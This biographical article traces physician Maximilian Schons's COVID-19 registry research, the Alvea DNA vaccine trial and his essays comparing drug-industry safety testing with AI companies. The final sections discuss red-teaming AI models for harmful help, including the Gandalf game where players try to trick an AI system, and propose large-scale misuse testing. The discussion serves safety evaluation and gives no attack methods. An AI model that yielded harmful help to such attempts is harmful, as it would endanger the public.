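# Maximilian Schons: from physician to brain emulation researcher

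## Medical background and COVID-19 research in Cologne

Maximilian Schons, who also publishes as Max Schons, is a physician who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of progress towards reproducing brains on computers. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and internal causal workings, as well as its behaviour, at a chosen level of biological detail. Schons explained in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models are not brain emulations, because they replicate some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

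Schons worked on a European registry of COVID-19 patients at University Hospital Cologne from its start in March 2020. In October 2021 he published a study of antibiotic use based on the registry. He then worked on a vaccine trial at the start-up Alvea, and received a doctorate from the University of Cologne in May 2023. In November 2024 he and Isaak Freeman began the project that became the brain emulation report. Schons's project page, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, dates the preprint to October 2025 and the final version to January 2026.

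### Medical training

The strongest evidence of Schons's medical training is a doctoral thesis on the effects of antibiotics in COVID-19 patients, *Auswirkungen der Antibiotikatherapie auf klinische Endpunkte bei COVID-19 Patient:innen* (2023). The medical faculty of the University of Cologne awarded the doctorate on 24 May 2023, and the university library lists the work as a "PhD thesis". German medical faculties award doctorates for research, while doctors qualify to practise through a separate state examination, so the thesis does not by itself show that Schons has a medical degree.

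Schons's thesis came from Department I of Internal Medicine at University Hospital Cologne, which is also the affiliation on Schons's journal articles. The author note to Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) lists an MD, senior positions in German medical research consortia and work as chief medical officer for life-science start-ups, all without names or dates. The note, the thesis title page and the journal affiliations don't mention a medical school, a year of qualification, a clinical specialty or a post treating patients.

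### The LEOSS registry

Early in the pandemic, doctors in Europe had little systematic information about which patients would become seriously ill. One way to get it was a patient registry, a research database of standardised clinical records from many hospitals. One such registry, the Lean European Open Survey on SARS-CoV-2 Infected Patients (LEOSS), began collecting cases in March 2020.

According to *First results of the "Lean European Open Survey"* (Jakob, Borgmann and colleagues, 2020), staff at each site filled in an online form on a platform that University Hospital Cologne had developed and ran on its own servers. They entered a case only after the patient's acute treatment had ended, and left out anything that could identify the person. The form recorded ages and laboratory values as ranges rather than exact figures. Staff entered data by phase of illness rather than day by day,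 recording whether the patient had received a given drug at all during each phase and usually only the one laboratory value furthest from normal.

Because the data were anonymous, sites did not need written consent. They could therefore include adults who were unconscious or too ill to sign, which matters in a study of severe disease. But anonymity also meant that nobody could follow patients up after discharge or work out the order of events within a phase.

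LEOSS divided the illness into four phases:

- uncomplicated: no symptoms or few
- complicated: a need for oxygen, or an equivalent deterioration
- critical: life-sustaining measures
- recovery: clinical improvement or discharge

Death was the alternative endpoint. Patients could skip phases but not return to an earlier one, so someone who moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward did not count as "complicated" again.

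Schons co-authored the first analysis, which covered 2,155 patients from 112 sites. Patients who were older, male, or had cardiovascular disease or diabetes were more likely to already be in a complicated stage at diagnosis, which confirmed earlier findings from elsewhere. The registry eventually reached 13,272 patients at 136 sites in 11 countries (Triebelhorn, Rüthrich and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of age, sex, and comorbidities on COVID-19 mortality*). Although the registry was called European, 96.6% of the patients came from Germany.

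Schons's thesis lists his contributions to the registry. He helped to write the study questionnaire and prepare the ethics application, which was approved. For the first six months he was responsible for the registry's website content, newsletter and social media. He supported new documentation staff at the hospitals and helped to communicate with outside bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Later, for half a year, he coordinated requests from researchers who wanted to analyse the data, and prepared the meetings of the registry's two governing boards. Most of this work was organisational, and the list gives him no title beyond doctoral candidate. The list is his own account, though he says his co-authors also gave the faculty a written statement of his contribution.

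He also co-authored research that others led. COVID Authors' automatically compiled profile, *Maximilian Schons*, lists two more LEOSS papers from 2021, both attempts to predict at diagnosis which patients would become critically ill.

### The antibiotics study

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors had reasons to prescribe them for COVID-19. Bacterial pneumonia can look much like COVID-19 at the bedside, and a bacterial infection on top of a viral one can be fatal. Still, prescribing seemed out of proportion to need. In published studies, under 10% of COVID-19 patients had bacterial infections, while over 60% were prescribed antibiotics. Unnecessary courses expose patients to side effects and favour resistant bacteria.

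In *All-cause mortality and disease progression in SARS-CoV-2-infected patients* (2021), Schons, Caliebe and colleagues asked whether patients who received antibiotics were less likely to die or move into a more severe phase than patients who did not. They focused on patients in the complicated phase who had low levels of procalcitonin in their blood, for whom the decision to give antibiotics is hard. The body releases more procalcitonin during bacterial infections, so a low level makes such an infection less likely. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, which is common in clinical practice but only a rough guide. According to figures Schons cites for pneumonia caught outside hospital, this threshold detects only 55% of bacterial cases and correctly rules out bacterial infection in 73% of the others.

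At the time of the analysis, LEOSS held 6,457 cases from March 2020 to February 2021, of which 4,189 included information on antibiotics. From these, the researchers removed patients under 18, cases with key data missing or censored, and 464 patients observed for less than 72 hours, which was too short for an antibiotic to show an effect. That left 3,627 people, of whom 508 (14%) died and 731 (20%) reached the critical phase. Antibiotic use rose with severity, from 26% of patients in the uncomplicated phase to 58% in the complicated phase and 84% in the critical phase.

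For the main comparison the team used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together relate to a yes-or-no outcome. With *p* as the probability of death, the full model has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × antibiotics + *b*₂ × sex + *b*₃ × age group + *b*₄ × other illnesses

The coefficient *b*₁ measures the difference between treated and untreated patients of the same sex, age group and burden of other illness. The team measured that burden with the Charlson index, a score that adds up chronic diseases. The team then removed factors step by step if they made no statistically significant difference. Schons set out the method with the project group. The statistician Amke Caliebe developed the regression models on a test dataset, and Schons adapted them and ran them on the real one.

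The main group had 996 patients. Of the 602 who received antibiotics, 99 (16%) died, compared with 39 (10%) of the 394 who received none. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, antibiotics had no significant association with death or with entry into the critical phase. Patients over 75 had 13 times the odds of death of those aged 18 to 55.

The same analysis in three other groups gave a less uniform picture.

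| Phase and procalcitonin level | Patients | Given antibiotics | Deaths | Move to next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, low | 996 | 60% | No significant link | No significant link |
| Complicated, high | 286 | 85% | More with antibiotics | No significant link |
| Uncomplicated, low | 1,045 | 38% | No significant link | More with antibiotics |
| Uncomplicated, high | 150 | 69% | No significant link | No significant link |

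Schons and colleagues strongly suspected that doctors gave antibiotics because patients were getting worse, which would explain why two of the eight results, taken at face value, suggest that antibiotics did harm.

Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and a hypothetical example shows how strong it can be. Suppose 100 patients are mildly ill and 5% of them will die, while another 100 are severely ill and 25% will die. Suppose also that antibiotics have no effect, and that doctors give them to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 21 will die, compared with 9 of the 100 untreated patients, so the antibiotics will appear to more than double the risk of death. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If the antibiotics prevented a fifth of the deaths among treated patients, about 17 would still die, compared with 9 untreated patients.

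The remedy is to compare patients who were equally ill when the doctor made the decision, but the LEOSS data did not allow this. Age, sex and chronic disease are poor indicators of how ill a patient was at that moment. Standard organ failure scores would have helped, but the full version was unavailable and the short version was missing for 1,905 of the 3,627 patients. Schons and colleagues called the lack of a marker of illness severity at that point probably the most substantial limitation of their analysis.

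The registry's lean design caused further problems. Any antibiotic counted, whatever the dose or duration, even one for a urinary infection unrelated to COVID-19. Within a phase, it was impossible to tell whether a patient had received the antibiotic before or after deteriorating. Procalcitonin values were missing for 1,024 patients, and because doctors usually order the test when they already suspect a bacterial infection, the patients who had one were not a random sample.

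Patients over 75 died more often than those aged 56 to 75 (27% versus 14%) but entered the critical phase less often (19% versus 27%). The critical phase was defined by life-sustaining measures, and the authors suggested that patients with many illnesses may have received palliative care instead. If so, the second outcome, progression, partly reflected decisions about how far to treat patients.

The paper gives odds ratios only for factors that reached statistical significance, so it has none for antibiotics in the main group. Readers can see that the data showed no clear effect, but not how large a benefit or harm remains possible. The paper states only that antibiotics "were not associated with positive effects". In his thesis, Schons goes further and concludes that the work provides evidence that antibiotics have no protective effect in these patients. The data support the paper's statement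 better than this conclusion.

Schons, Caliebe and colleagues' *Correction to: All-cause mortality and disease progression*, published in December 2021, only restored the missing middle initial of co-author Susana M. Nunes de Miranda.

Other evidence mostly supports this. The thesis discusses a British study of 629 patients at two hospitals where the guideline was to withhold antibiotics below an even stricter procalcitonin threshold, 0.25. Patients below the threshold received far fewer antibiotics than those above it, and their rate of infectious complications was not significantly different. But Schons also cites an American study of 611 patients in which procalcitonin added nothing significant when a patient already showed all the clinical signs of bacterial pneumonia.

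In their 2021 paper, Schons and his co-authors called for more comprehensive studies and named a newer German cohort, the National Pandemic Cohort Network, as a place to do them. Friedrichs and Wenz (2025) used that cohort to compare patients who did and did not receive antibiotics at admission to hospital, which at least defined the treatment groups from the start. Anette Friedrichs was the last author on Schons's paper and had helped to shape its question. The Microbiologist reported that 467 of the 1,149 patients with moderate disease, or 41%, had received antibiotics, and that the study found no benefit. Doctors still chose whom to treat, so the sicker-patient problem remains, but a second cohort with a clearer starting point makes the original finding more believable.

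### Effective altruism

Alongside his hospital work, Schons was active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members work on pandemics and AI risk. An older profile on the movement's online forum, under the name mxschons, describes him as a physician in "data-driven infectious disease research" and an aspiring effective altruist.

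Schons wrote mostly about practical matters. The posts listed under mxschons include announcements of a 2019 meeting of German local groups and of a workshop on power and governance with Carin Ism, part of a Cologne series. He told one reader that the organisers might record the event and publish the files. He also asked whether the movement's handbook would appear as an audiobook and in the ten or so languages most common among its members.

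The announcement closest to his medical work was for a "Responsible Biorisk Reduction Workshop" in Oxford in May 2020. It was aimed at people from diverse backgrounds who were sympathetic to effective altruism and eager to help reduce global catastrophic biological risks, meaning pandemics or other biological events that could endanger humanity as a whole. The workshop was scheduled for two months after LEOSS began, but there is no record of whether it took place. Schons later ran two donation workshops to decide where to give €50,000 and announced a full-day €25,000 "Giving Game" in Berlin for 30 December 2022.

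## The vaccine trial at the start-up Alvea

Schons's next known employer, the biotechnology start-up Alvea, had close ties to effective altruism. Kyle Fish, Grigory Khimulya, Ethan Alley and Cate Hall founded it in late 2021, soon after the WHO reported Omicron, a coronavirus variant that partly evaded existing immunity. They wanted to make a booster for poorer countries. When Alvea designed its vaccine, more than 60% of the world's population had received at least one COVID-19 dose, but only 13.7% of people in low-income countries had, according to *Safety and immunogenicity of DNA omicron booster Alveavax-v1.2* (Schons, Odendahl and colleagues, 2025). The leading mRNA vaccines were expensive and needed cold storage until they reached the clinic.

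Alvea's candidate, Alveavax-v1.2, consisted of plasmids (small rings of DNA) carrying the gene for the spike protein of Omicron BA.2, a subvariant that was then spreading. After an injection, some of the recipient's cells take up the DNA and make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The DNA was "naked", meaning it was in a salt solution without a coating to help it enter cells. The vaccine also had no adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Leaving out the coating and adjuvant kept the vaccine simple to make. It was also stable at room temperature for at least six months. India had already authorised a DNA vaccine, ZyCoV-D, for emergency use.

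The founders planned a three-month sprint and recruited 35 people within eight weeks. Schons writes on his website, *Technical Consulting & Program Management*, that he "ran clinical operations as CMO at Alvea". CMO normally stands for chief medical officer, a post also mentioned in the author note to his 2026 essay. He had helped plan large studies before. He worked on LEOSS and, according to the website, co-wrote the proposal for Germany's National Pandemic Cohort Network.

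The trial's documents contain little information about what Schons did. He is the first author of the paper, but its "author contributions" section contains thanks to people who helped with the trial instead of a list of the authors' tasks. Tobias Odendahl, the second author, signed the cover letter of an earlier manuscript, *Safety and Immunogenicity of a DNA SARS-CoV-2 vaccine (Alveavax-v1.2)* (2023), as "Head of Trial". Schons may therefore have overseen clinical work in general while Odendahl ran this study, but no document shows how they divided the work. The manuscript's declaration of interests lists Schons as a former employee and shareholder of Alvea, without dates.

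### From founding to first dose in 174 days

A phase I trial is a first, small study of a new drug or vaccine in people, mainly to test safety and dose. Before starting one, a company has to test the product in animals, manufacture it to medical standards and convince a regulator that the trial is acceptable. Several advisers told Alvea's founders to expect to spend about five years before they could apply to start a trial. By the company's count, it began its trial 174 days after its founding.

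According to Schons's later account, the team chose the trial country early because regulators require different animal tests and stability data, which determine what a company has to order. The team compared at least ten jurisdictions, looking for a suitable population, clear rules, quick decisions and a reputable regulator. Australia, Canada and South Africa were the finalists. Alvea chose South Africa and set a deadline of 18 March 2022 to submit the application, provided the animal studies went well.

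Schons saw each outside supplier as a point where the whole project could fail, so Alvea at first hired several contractors at once for manufacturing, animal testing and parts of the trial preparation. It dropped contractors whose work disappointed, even while the trial was running. The team itself designed the trial protocol and carried out the first steps in making the vaccine's starting material, because it could do these jobs reliably.

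Khimulya, Alvea's former chief executive, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Speedrun a New Drug Application* that making the DNA took just over two months, after Alvea's staff had reworked the schedule with the manufacturer. The first manufacturers Alvea approached had quoted about two years, and others thought they could do it in one year. He recommended using a manufacturer's standard process where possible, since many manufacturers develop a new one for each customer. The team wrote the final trial application in 48 hours because the same small group had prepared its parts in parallel. Khimulya said this usually takes four months, but he based that figure on conversations with a few experts on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had found no solid statistics.

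Khimulya blamed delays mainly on slow operations inside the industry rather than on regulators, and he found South African officials receptive to scientific arguments. Alvea's trial went through South Africa's regulator, although Statecraft introduced the interview as proof that companies could move faster through the FDA's process.

Alvea's speed record measures the time from company founding to trial, as Matthew Stork, a biologics manufacturing specialist formerly at Pfizer, pointed out. Pfizer and Moderna had gone from receiving a viral sequence to starting a trial in about two months. They had existing staff and vaccine platforms, so Alvea's achievement is still impressive for a new company. But in an outbreak, the important measure is how soon a vaccine against the new virus reaches people, whatever the company's age. Alvea announced at its launch in February 2022 that it had begun animal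 studies of a BA.2 vaccine, and the first volunteers came for screening on 30 June, more than four months later.

A former Alvea employee with 15 years in the industry gave two further reasons for the speed: the vaccine followed the design of ZyCoV-D, and the company did not apply to the American or European regulator. The employee still placed Alvea among the fastest 0.1% of programmes in 35 years, but acknowledged that colleagues had found faster ones.

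The company's starting date is also uncertain. Counting back 174 days from 30 June 2022 gives 7 January, but in mid-February the founders counted 60 days since the company's inception, which implies a start in mid-December. The trial would then have begun after about 194 days. The company may have counted the 174 days from its legal registration, or used a different event as the start of the trial.

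### How the trial worked

The trial took place at seven non-hospital sites in South Africa. Of 238 people screened, 130 enrolled. They were healthy, HIV-negative adults aged 18 to 65 who had received a single dose of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine at least 60 days earlier. A computer assigned them randomly to one of four Alveavax groups or to a second dose of the Janssen vaccine. Participants and site staff knew who received what, but laboratory staff did not.

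First studies of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate rarely compare it with a licensed vaccine. Schons believed Alvea's was the only one to do so, which he called "insane". Without the comparison, a disappointing antibody result could have had several explanations, and the team could not have told which was right.

The first ten participants received either the lowest dose or the Janssen vaccine, and no more than five of them were vaccinated on the first day. An independent doctor reviewed at least 24 hours of safety data before the team moved to higher doses, and repeated this check after the first five people received the highest dose. Each participant had one vaccination visit and was then followed for about six months.

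To measure the response, a national laboratory in Johannesburg determined each person's antibody titre, a measure of the amount of antibody in the blood, before vaccination and on day 28. The results use a geometric mean, which prevents a few very high values from dominating:

average fold change = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *r* is one participant's titre on day 28 divided by their titre at the start, and *n* is the number of participants. If one person's antibodies double and another's halve, the average fold change is 1, or no change.

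| Group | People | Starting titre | Fold change by day 28 (95% confidence interval) | Unprompted reports of adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg into the skin | 20 | 556 | 1.15 (0.72–1.83) | 40% |
| 2 mg into the skin | 40 | 562 | 0.94 (0.66–1.33) | 52.5% |
| 8 mg into the skin, in four injections | 20 | 600 | 1.01 (0.61–1.66) | 80% |
| 8 mg under the skin | 10 | 722 | 1.04 (0.41–2.62) | 70% |
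| Janssen, into the muscle | 40 | 518 | 1.33 (0.91–1.95) | 72.5% |

### Safety and antibody results

Most reactions were mild to moderate and passed quickly. On the day of vaccination, 15% of people who had Alveavax injected into the skin reported pain at the site, compared with 42.5% of the Janssen group. Other symptoms were more common with Alveavax, with 16% reporting fatigue, compared with 2.5% for Janssen, and 27% reporting headache, compared with 17.5%. In the 8 mg group with four injections, two people had moderate fatigue and one had severe fatigue on the fifth and sixth days.

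One Alveavax participant had all three serious adverse events: a chest infection that required a hospital stay, a blockage of hardened stool, and a pregnancy that resulted in a healthy baby. Nobody died, and the investigators judged all three events unrelated to the vaccine.

Schons and colleagues concluded that the vaccine was safe and well tolerated. The data support this for common, short-term reactions, but 90 people are too few to rule out rarer harms. If a serious reaction occurred in 3% of recipients, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none among 90 people.

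All five confidence intervals for the change in antibodies include 1, so none of the groups had a statistically significant rise. Higher doses of DNA did not produce more antibodies, although the highest dose was 16 times the lowest. The interval for the 2 mg group makes an average rise of more than about a third unlikely. The intervals for the smaller groups are too wide to exclude a useful effect. The researchers had not based the group sizes on a calculation of how many people they would need to detect one.

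The Janssen booster also failed to produce a significant rise, even though the vaccine was known to work, so the trial may have been a poor test of any booster in this population. The researchers identified past infection by antibodies against a part of the virus called the nucleocapsid, and about 81% of participants had them. Many may have started with antibody levels so high that another dose could add little. Among the 25 participants without signs of past infection, starting levels were lower, and the rises tended to be larger in the lowest-dose and Janssen groups. This fits the explanation, but 25 people across five groups are too few to confirm it.

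Schons and colleagues also noted that the starting titres resembled those Pfizer had reported after its updated booster. This comparison is weaker support, since different laboratories and tests may not measure titres on the same scale.

Alvea had hoped that a single, relatively weak DNA dose would be enough because recipients already had some immunity, but that immunity also made an additional response hard to detect. The company's 2023 manuscript concluded that naked DNA vaccines "seem insufficient" to raise antibodies further in people who start with high levels. The trial provides no evidence that Alveavax worked as a booster, but the Janssen result makes it hard to attribute this to the DNA alone.

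Antibodies are only part of the immune response, and the vaccine could in principle have strengthened protection by immune cells. The protocol listed tests of cellular responses, but the researchers did not run them. Only one participant caught COVID-19 during the study, which was too few cases to compare protection between the groups. The researchers told people with low antibody levels about their results and recommended a licensed vaccine.

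The findings may not apply to people with HIV or other illnesses, or to those whose first vaccine was an mRNA one. Trials of other DNA vaccines used needle-free injectors or brief electrical pulses to improve the response, while Alvea used ordinary needles because clinics everywhere have them. Staff trained by video delivered the full dose in 97% of injections into the skin. The trial sites kept the vaccine in refrigerators, so they didn't make use of its storage advantage.

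The team released its data two years before a journal published the results. Schons (2023), in *Phase I clinical trial dataset*, made the anonymised records of individual participants public on 2 November 2023, and anyone may reuse them. The study protocol, analysis plan and full study report are also freely available. The October 2023 manuscript was addressed to the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, but the paper appeared in *iScience* on 10 November 2025. There is no public explanation for the two-year gap. The paper repeats the manuscript's claim to be the first report of a DNA COVID-19 booster in humans, along with the same literature search, so it is safer to read the claim as applying to 2023.

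### Closure in 2023

Alvea dropped the vaccine while participants were still in follow-up. By Fish's account, the early antibody results were underwhelming, new variants were appearing more often, and regulators had begun to approve updated mRNA vaccines more quickly. The company then tried to develop a more ambitious vaccine that people could inhale without help and that would work against many variants. It gave itself about four months to prepare a trial application, but the experimental results were not convincing enough to go ahead.

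Meanwhile, philanthropic funding and biotechnology investment shrank. Alvea made two rounds of layoffs in 2023 and tried selling its development expertise to other companies. In the *Alvea Wind Down Announcement*, published on 1 November 2023, the company said it had found no path compelling enough to justify years of further investment. It returned its remaining money to investors. About 50 people had worked there in all, and some moved to Panoplia Laboratories, a new nonprofit that Alvea had helped start.

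### The critic and Schons's replies

After the announcement, Stork praised Alvea's speed but argued that the team had too few people with experience in vaccines. Stork thought the team was right to ignore veterans who called the schedule impossible, but wrong to discount what the industry knew about the product and its competitors. Stork added that it was hard for someone with a mortgage and a child to join a short, risky project.

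Schons agreed about experience. He considered recruitment a general problem for start-ups, and wrote that Alvea eventually attracted many mid-career staff, some of whom liked being able to commit for only three months.

They disagreed more about competition. Pfizer had announced an Omicron vaccine in December 2021 and started testing it the next month. Since the first COVID-19 vaccine had taken eight months from trial to authorisation, Stork thought the arrival of an updated one in September 2022 was predictable. Stork also considered COVID-19 vaccines one of the least neglected causes, because billions were already going into them.

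Schons, posting as mxschons, replied that Alvea had expected the mRNA booster and never meant to compete for the same customers. As far as he could tell, nobody else was developing a booster suited to low- and middle-income countries. He pointed to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was less effective than the mRNA vaccines but by one estimate had saved the most lives because poorer countries could obtain it more easily. Stork accepted this but noted that Fish had listed the faster approval of Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA updates among the reasons for abandoning Alveavax.

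In February 2022, John Nkengasong, the director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said that logistics and vaccine hesitancy had overtaken supply as the main obstacles to vaccination. A vaccine that needed no freezer could have helped with the logistics but not the hesitancy.

Stork's third objection was that plasmid vaccines had generally performed poorly. Schons answered that Alvea knew this, but that nobody had tested one as a booster against a new variant in people with existing immunity. He called it "certainly the riskiest bet but a valid scientific hypothesis worth testing". This is a reasonable defence of running a small trial, but a weaker one of building a company around the product. The result supported Stork's scepticism more than Alvea's hope.

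### Schons's lessons

In notes dated 2 November 2023, Schons wrote that more experience early on could have prevented many operational and research mistakes. He argued that a project sometimes needs someone with 4,000 hours of work experience rather than someone with 40 hours of research. He didn't list the mistakes, but Fish described several. Alvea had kept spending at the pace of its first sprint for too long, and unusual early decisions about ownership and governance made it harder to raise money. It had also put off thinking about long-term strategy until after the sprint.

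Schons recommended hiring across borders. Alvea employed about half of its 45-person team through firms that formally employ staff abroad on another company's behalf, and he could not have joined without this flexibility. He also defended quality checks and audits of contractors as protection against later disasters. He described these practices in more detail in a series on drug development.

His broadest conclusion was that effective altruists undervalued vaccines and treatments as defences against pandemics. He argued that ambulances and fire engines arrive within minutes, while international plans allowed 100 days for a vaccine response. He wanted someone to work out how to deliver that response in 100 hours, by keeping candidate vaccines ready and testing them among the contacts of the first patients.

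## Writing on drug development and AI companies

On 2 November 2023, the day after Alvea announced its closure, Schons posted a six-part introduction to drug development on the Effective Altruism Forum. A year later he drew on the same material for an article arguing that AI companies test their products far less rigorously than drug companies do.

### The drug development series

The series began because Alvea could not find an overview of the whole process for staff new to the industry. *Drug Development Explainer Series* (mxschons and kta, 2023) takes beginners 45 to 60 minutes to read and explains the system without debating its overall value. Kirsten Angeles co-wrote it. The forum post credits James Smith, a former colleague, with "input", while Schons's introduction to the series on his website lists Smith as a full collaborator. The six parts cover the people involved, the path from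 idea to approval, the history of regulation, further reading, Alvea as a case study, and Schons's conclusions.

The second part, *The Blueprint of Drug Development*, follows a drug from idea to approval. Researchers screen many compounds, sometimes thousands by computer, and test promising ones in cells. They then study how the drug behaves in animals and use the highest dose that causes no observed harm to work out a safe starting dose for people. This preclinical stage takes about 31 months on average. Before each clinical trial, a regulator and an independent ethics board must agree that it is safe.

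| Trial phase | Typical participants | Average duration | Average number of trials | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: safety and dose | Up to 100 | 1.6 years | 1.7 | $4 million |
| II: first evidence that the drug works | 100–500 | 2.9 years | 2.0 | $13 million |
| III: evidence for approval | 500–5,000 or more | 3.8 years | 2.8 | $20 million |
| IV: studies after approval | 100–1,500 or more | Not given | 3.2 | $20 million |

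About one development programme in seven ends in approval, with rates ranging from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines. After approval, the company has to keep reporting on safety and needs new approval to change the dose, the use or the manufacturing process.

Schons describes detailed controls on drug manufacturing. One trained worker carries out a step and initials the record, and a second watches and initials it too. A quality department that does not answer to the production team reviews the complete record before any patient receives the drug.

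*Origins of the Drug Regulation Industry* gives a less admiring history. Many rules followed disasters. For example, a 1938 US law required proof of safety after a badly formulated antibiotic killed more than a hundred people. But regulators also overreacted. In a 1969 study of a vaccine against group A streptococcus, two or three of 21 healthy volunteers developed rheumatic fever. The FDA banned such vaccines from 1979 to 2006, which stifled research.

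In the final part, Schons wrote that many of the lessons were general principles for working on "high-stakes products". These included getting independent opinions, keeping thorough records and taking no shortcuts. He also wrote that drug development can be very agile despite heavy regulation, depending on the people involved.

### From drug companies to AI companies

Schons applied these lessons to AI in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, and posted its key points on the forum as mxschons on 13 November 2024. Many writers had already looked to the FDA for ideas about regulating AI, but Schons focused more on what drug companies themselves do. He argued that they spend most of their development budget on quality and safety, share the work with many separate parties, declare a drug safe only for a stated use, and test risk statistically under real conditions.

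Drug development guards against accidental harm to the people who take a drug, but it has no process for stopping someone from using a drug as a weapon. Deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI, and Schons wrote that the AI industry would have to look elsewhere for guidance on it. He took this limit of the comparison as a reason for AI companies to do more than drug companies.

### What the 50–90% figure counts

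Estimates of the cost of an approved drug run from under $1 billion to over $2 billion. Schons took $1 billion as an example and divided it roughly as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $335 million |
| Failed candidates, abandoned mostly because they were unsafe or did not work | $330 million |
| Preclinical work, including animal experiments | $225 million |
| Process development and manufacturing, with up to $66 million for quality requirements | $100 million |

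He counted clinical trials, animal studies, failed candidates and the extra cost of manufacturing to medical standards as quality and safety. He based his percentage on an estimated ratio of development costs to safety costs, not on a sum of individual costs. He put the ratio between 1:1 and 1:10, depending on the type of drug and the definitions. Safety is 50% of the total at 1:1 and 10/11, or about 91%, at 1:10.

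In his own breakdown, trials, failures and manufacturing quality account for $731 million of $990 million without counting any animal studies. That is 74%, which falls within that range.

But trials also establish whether a drug works, and companies drop many candidates because they don't work. Without the failed candidates, the share falls to 41%. If only half of the remaining trial costs count as safety, an arbitrary split, it falls to 24%, again before counting animal studies. Schons acknowledged that the costs were hard to separate because the whole process aims at a safe and reliable drug. The 50–90% is therefore better understood as the cost of finding out whether a product works and is safe.

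Some of the cost comes from tying up capital for years rather than from spending. Schons put this share at 25–50% of each category. It could explain most of the difference between the $335 million and the roughly $153 million found by multiplying the number of trials by their average cost.

For AI companies, he estimated that training accounts for more than 95% of the cost of deploying a model and safety testing for a low single-digit percentage. His evidence was thin, consisting of an estimate that ChatGPT had cost $100 million and the word of unnamed industry insiders. The comparison is also uneven because the drug figure includes abandoned products and tests of effectiveness, while the AI figure leaves out abandoned training runs and tests of how well a model performs. These numbers therefore can't measure the gap in safety spending, though it may well be large.

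He recommended that AI companies spend a comparatively modest amount on assurance, at least a tenth of what they spend on training and perhaps more. He noted that some AI experts wanted a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Outside checks

A drug company depends on many people it does not employ. Contractors make the drug and help run the trials, doctors recruit the patients, and independent boards review ethics and safety data. Schons stressed that these people are legally accountable and can lose their licences or go to prison if they neglect their duties.

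Schons listed these roles in a long table and looked for an AI equivalent of each. For ethics committees, safety boards, auditors, public trial registers and monitoring after release, he wrote "Not a standard". He found some early counterparts, such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said he would prefer AI companies to have to deal with multiple committees and independent boards, much as they have to find data centres and chips.

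Other specialists favoured similar measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts assessed 27 ways to reduce risk. Third-party audits before release and reporting of safety incidents were among the three that stood out. The survey measured expert opinion, so it can't show that audits prevent harm.

The drug industry's outside parties are also less independent than the table suggests. In *Stakeholders in Drug Development*, Schons and his collaborators explain that the company developing a drug chooses its contractors and sets up the monitoring committee for its trial. The contractors have a commercial interest in pleasing the company. Inspections and fines help keep them honest. Regulators inspect nearly everyone, often without warning, and pharmaceutical companies paid $33 billion in US fines between 2003 and 2016.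 Schons's table lists the AI equivalent of a regulatory agency as "Unclear". AI companies that merely hired more outside evaluators would be copying the drug industry's use of contractors without its inspections.

### Safe for what use?

Drug companies test a drug in a particular group of patients and may market it only for uses that the evidence supports. Schons argued that AI companies, by contrast, generalise from their safety tests to customers and settings very different from the test conditions.

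This is the weakest of his four claims as a template, because a general-purpose AI model has no single stated use. The same model may write software, discuss a medical symptom and answer a chemistry question. Schons anticipated this objection and replied that if a model's abilities are too broad to test, the company should narrow its uses until conclusive testing is possible. Many drugs could also help with several diseases, but their makers must collect evidence for each disease. He suggested training some models only on code, or only on biology, so that each would need fewer kinds of tests.

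The reply works best for accidents. A hospital could test a model for one task, with its own patients and staff, and refuse to use it for anything else. Stating a model's intended use does little to prevent misuse, because someone planning an attack will ignore it. Training on a narrow subject removes some dangerous abilities but can leave the one that matters most. For example, a model trained only on biology would still need testing for whether it could help with biological weapons. It would also lack the breadth that makes general-purpose models useful, and Schons did not estimate the size of that loss.

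Doctors also decide who gets a prescription, and pharmacists control the supply. In the United States, doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses other than the stated one, so even for drugs, the stated use restricts marketing more than treatment. Most chatbot users have no one in a role like the doctor's.

### Testing misuse like a side effect

Before a drug goes on sale, its developer tests it on growing numbers of people under controlled conditions. Schons found no equivalent stage in AI development, where companies went from internal and expert testing to a gradual public release. Tests for dangerous abilities typically involved 3 to 10 specialists trying to get harmful help from a model. Even if they failed, another equally capable team might succeed.

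He proposed repeating such tests with many independent teams of the same skill and budget. The number needed follows from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If each team has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* teams fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives, for small *p*:

*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

It would therefore take about 3,000 failures, with no successes, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams could succeed.

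The cost of testing depends on the attacker. Schons used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from amateurs with about $1,000 to states with $1 billion. A test with 3,000 teams at $1 million each would cost $3 billion, about 100 times his figure for a phase III trial. To show that testing on this scale was achievable, he pointed to Gandalf, an online game by the company Lakera in which players try to trick an AI system. Players had spent a combined 25 years on it over more than a million sessions, or about 13 minutes per session. This is evidence that amateurs will make many brief attempts, but weak evidence that thousands of serious ones could be organised.

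A low success rate is also less reassuring for AI than for drugs. Schons assumed that about 1,000 groups in the world could spend $1 million on misusing AI. If all of them tried and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A drug that fails once in 1,000 uses harms one patient, while a single successful misuse of AI could harm thousands of people. Schons acknowledged that many capable groups would never try, and that his test would not fully protect against catastrophe.

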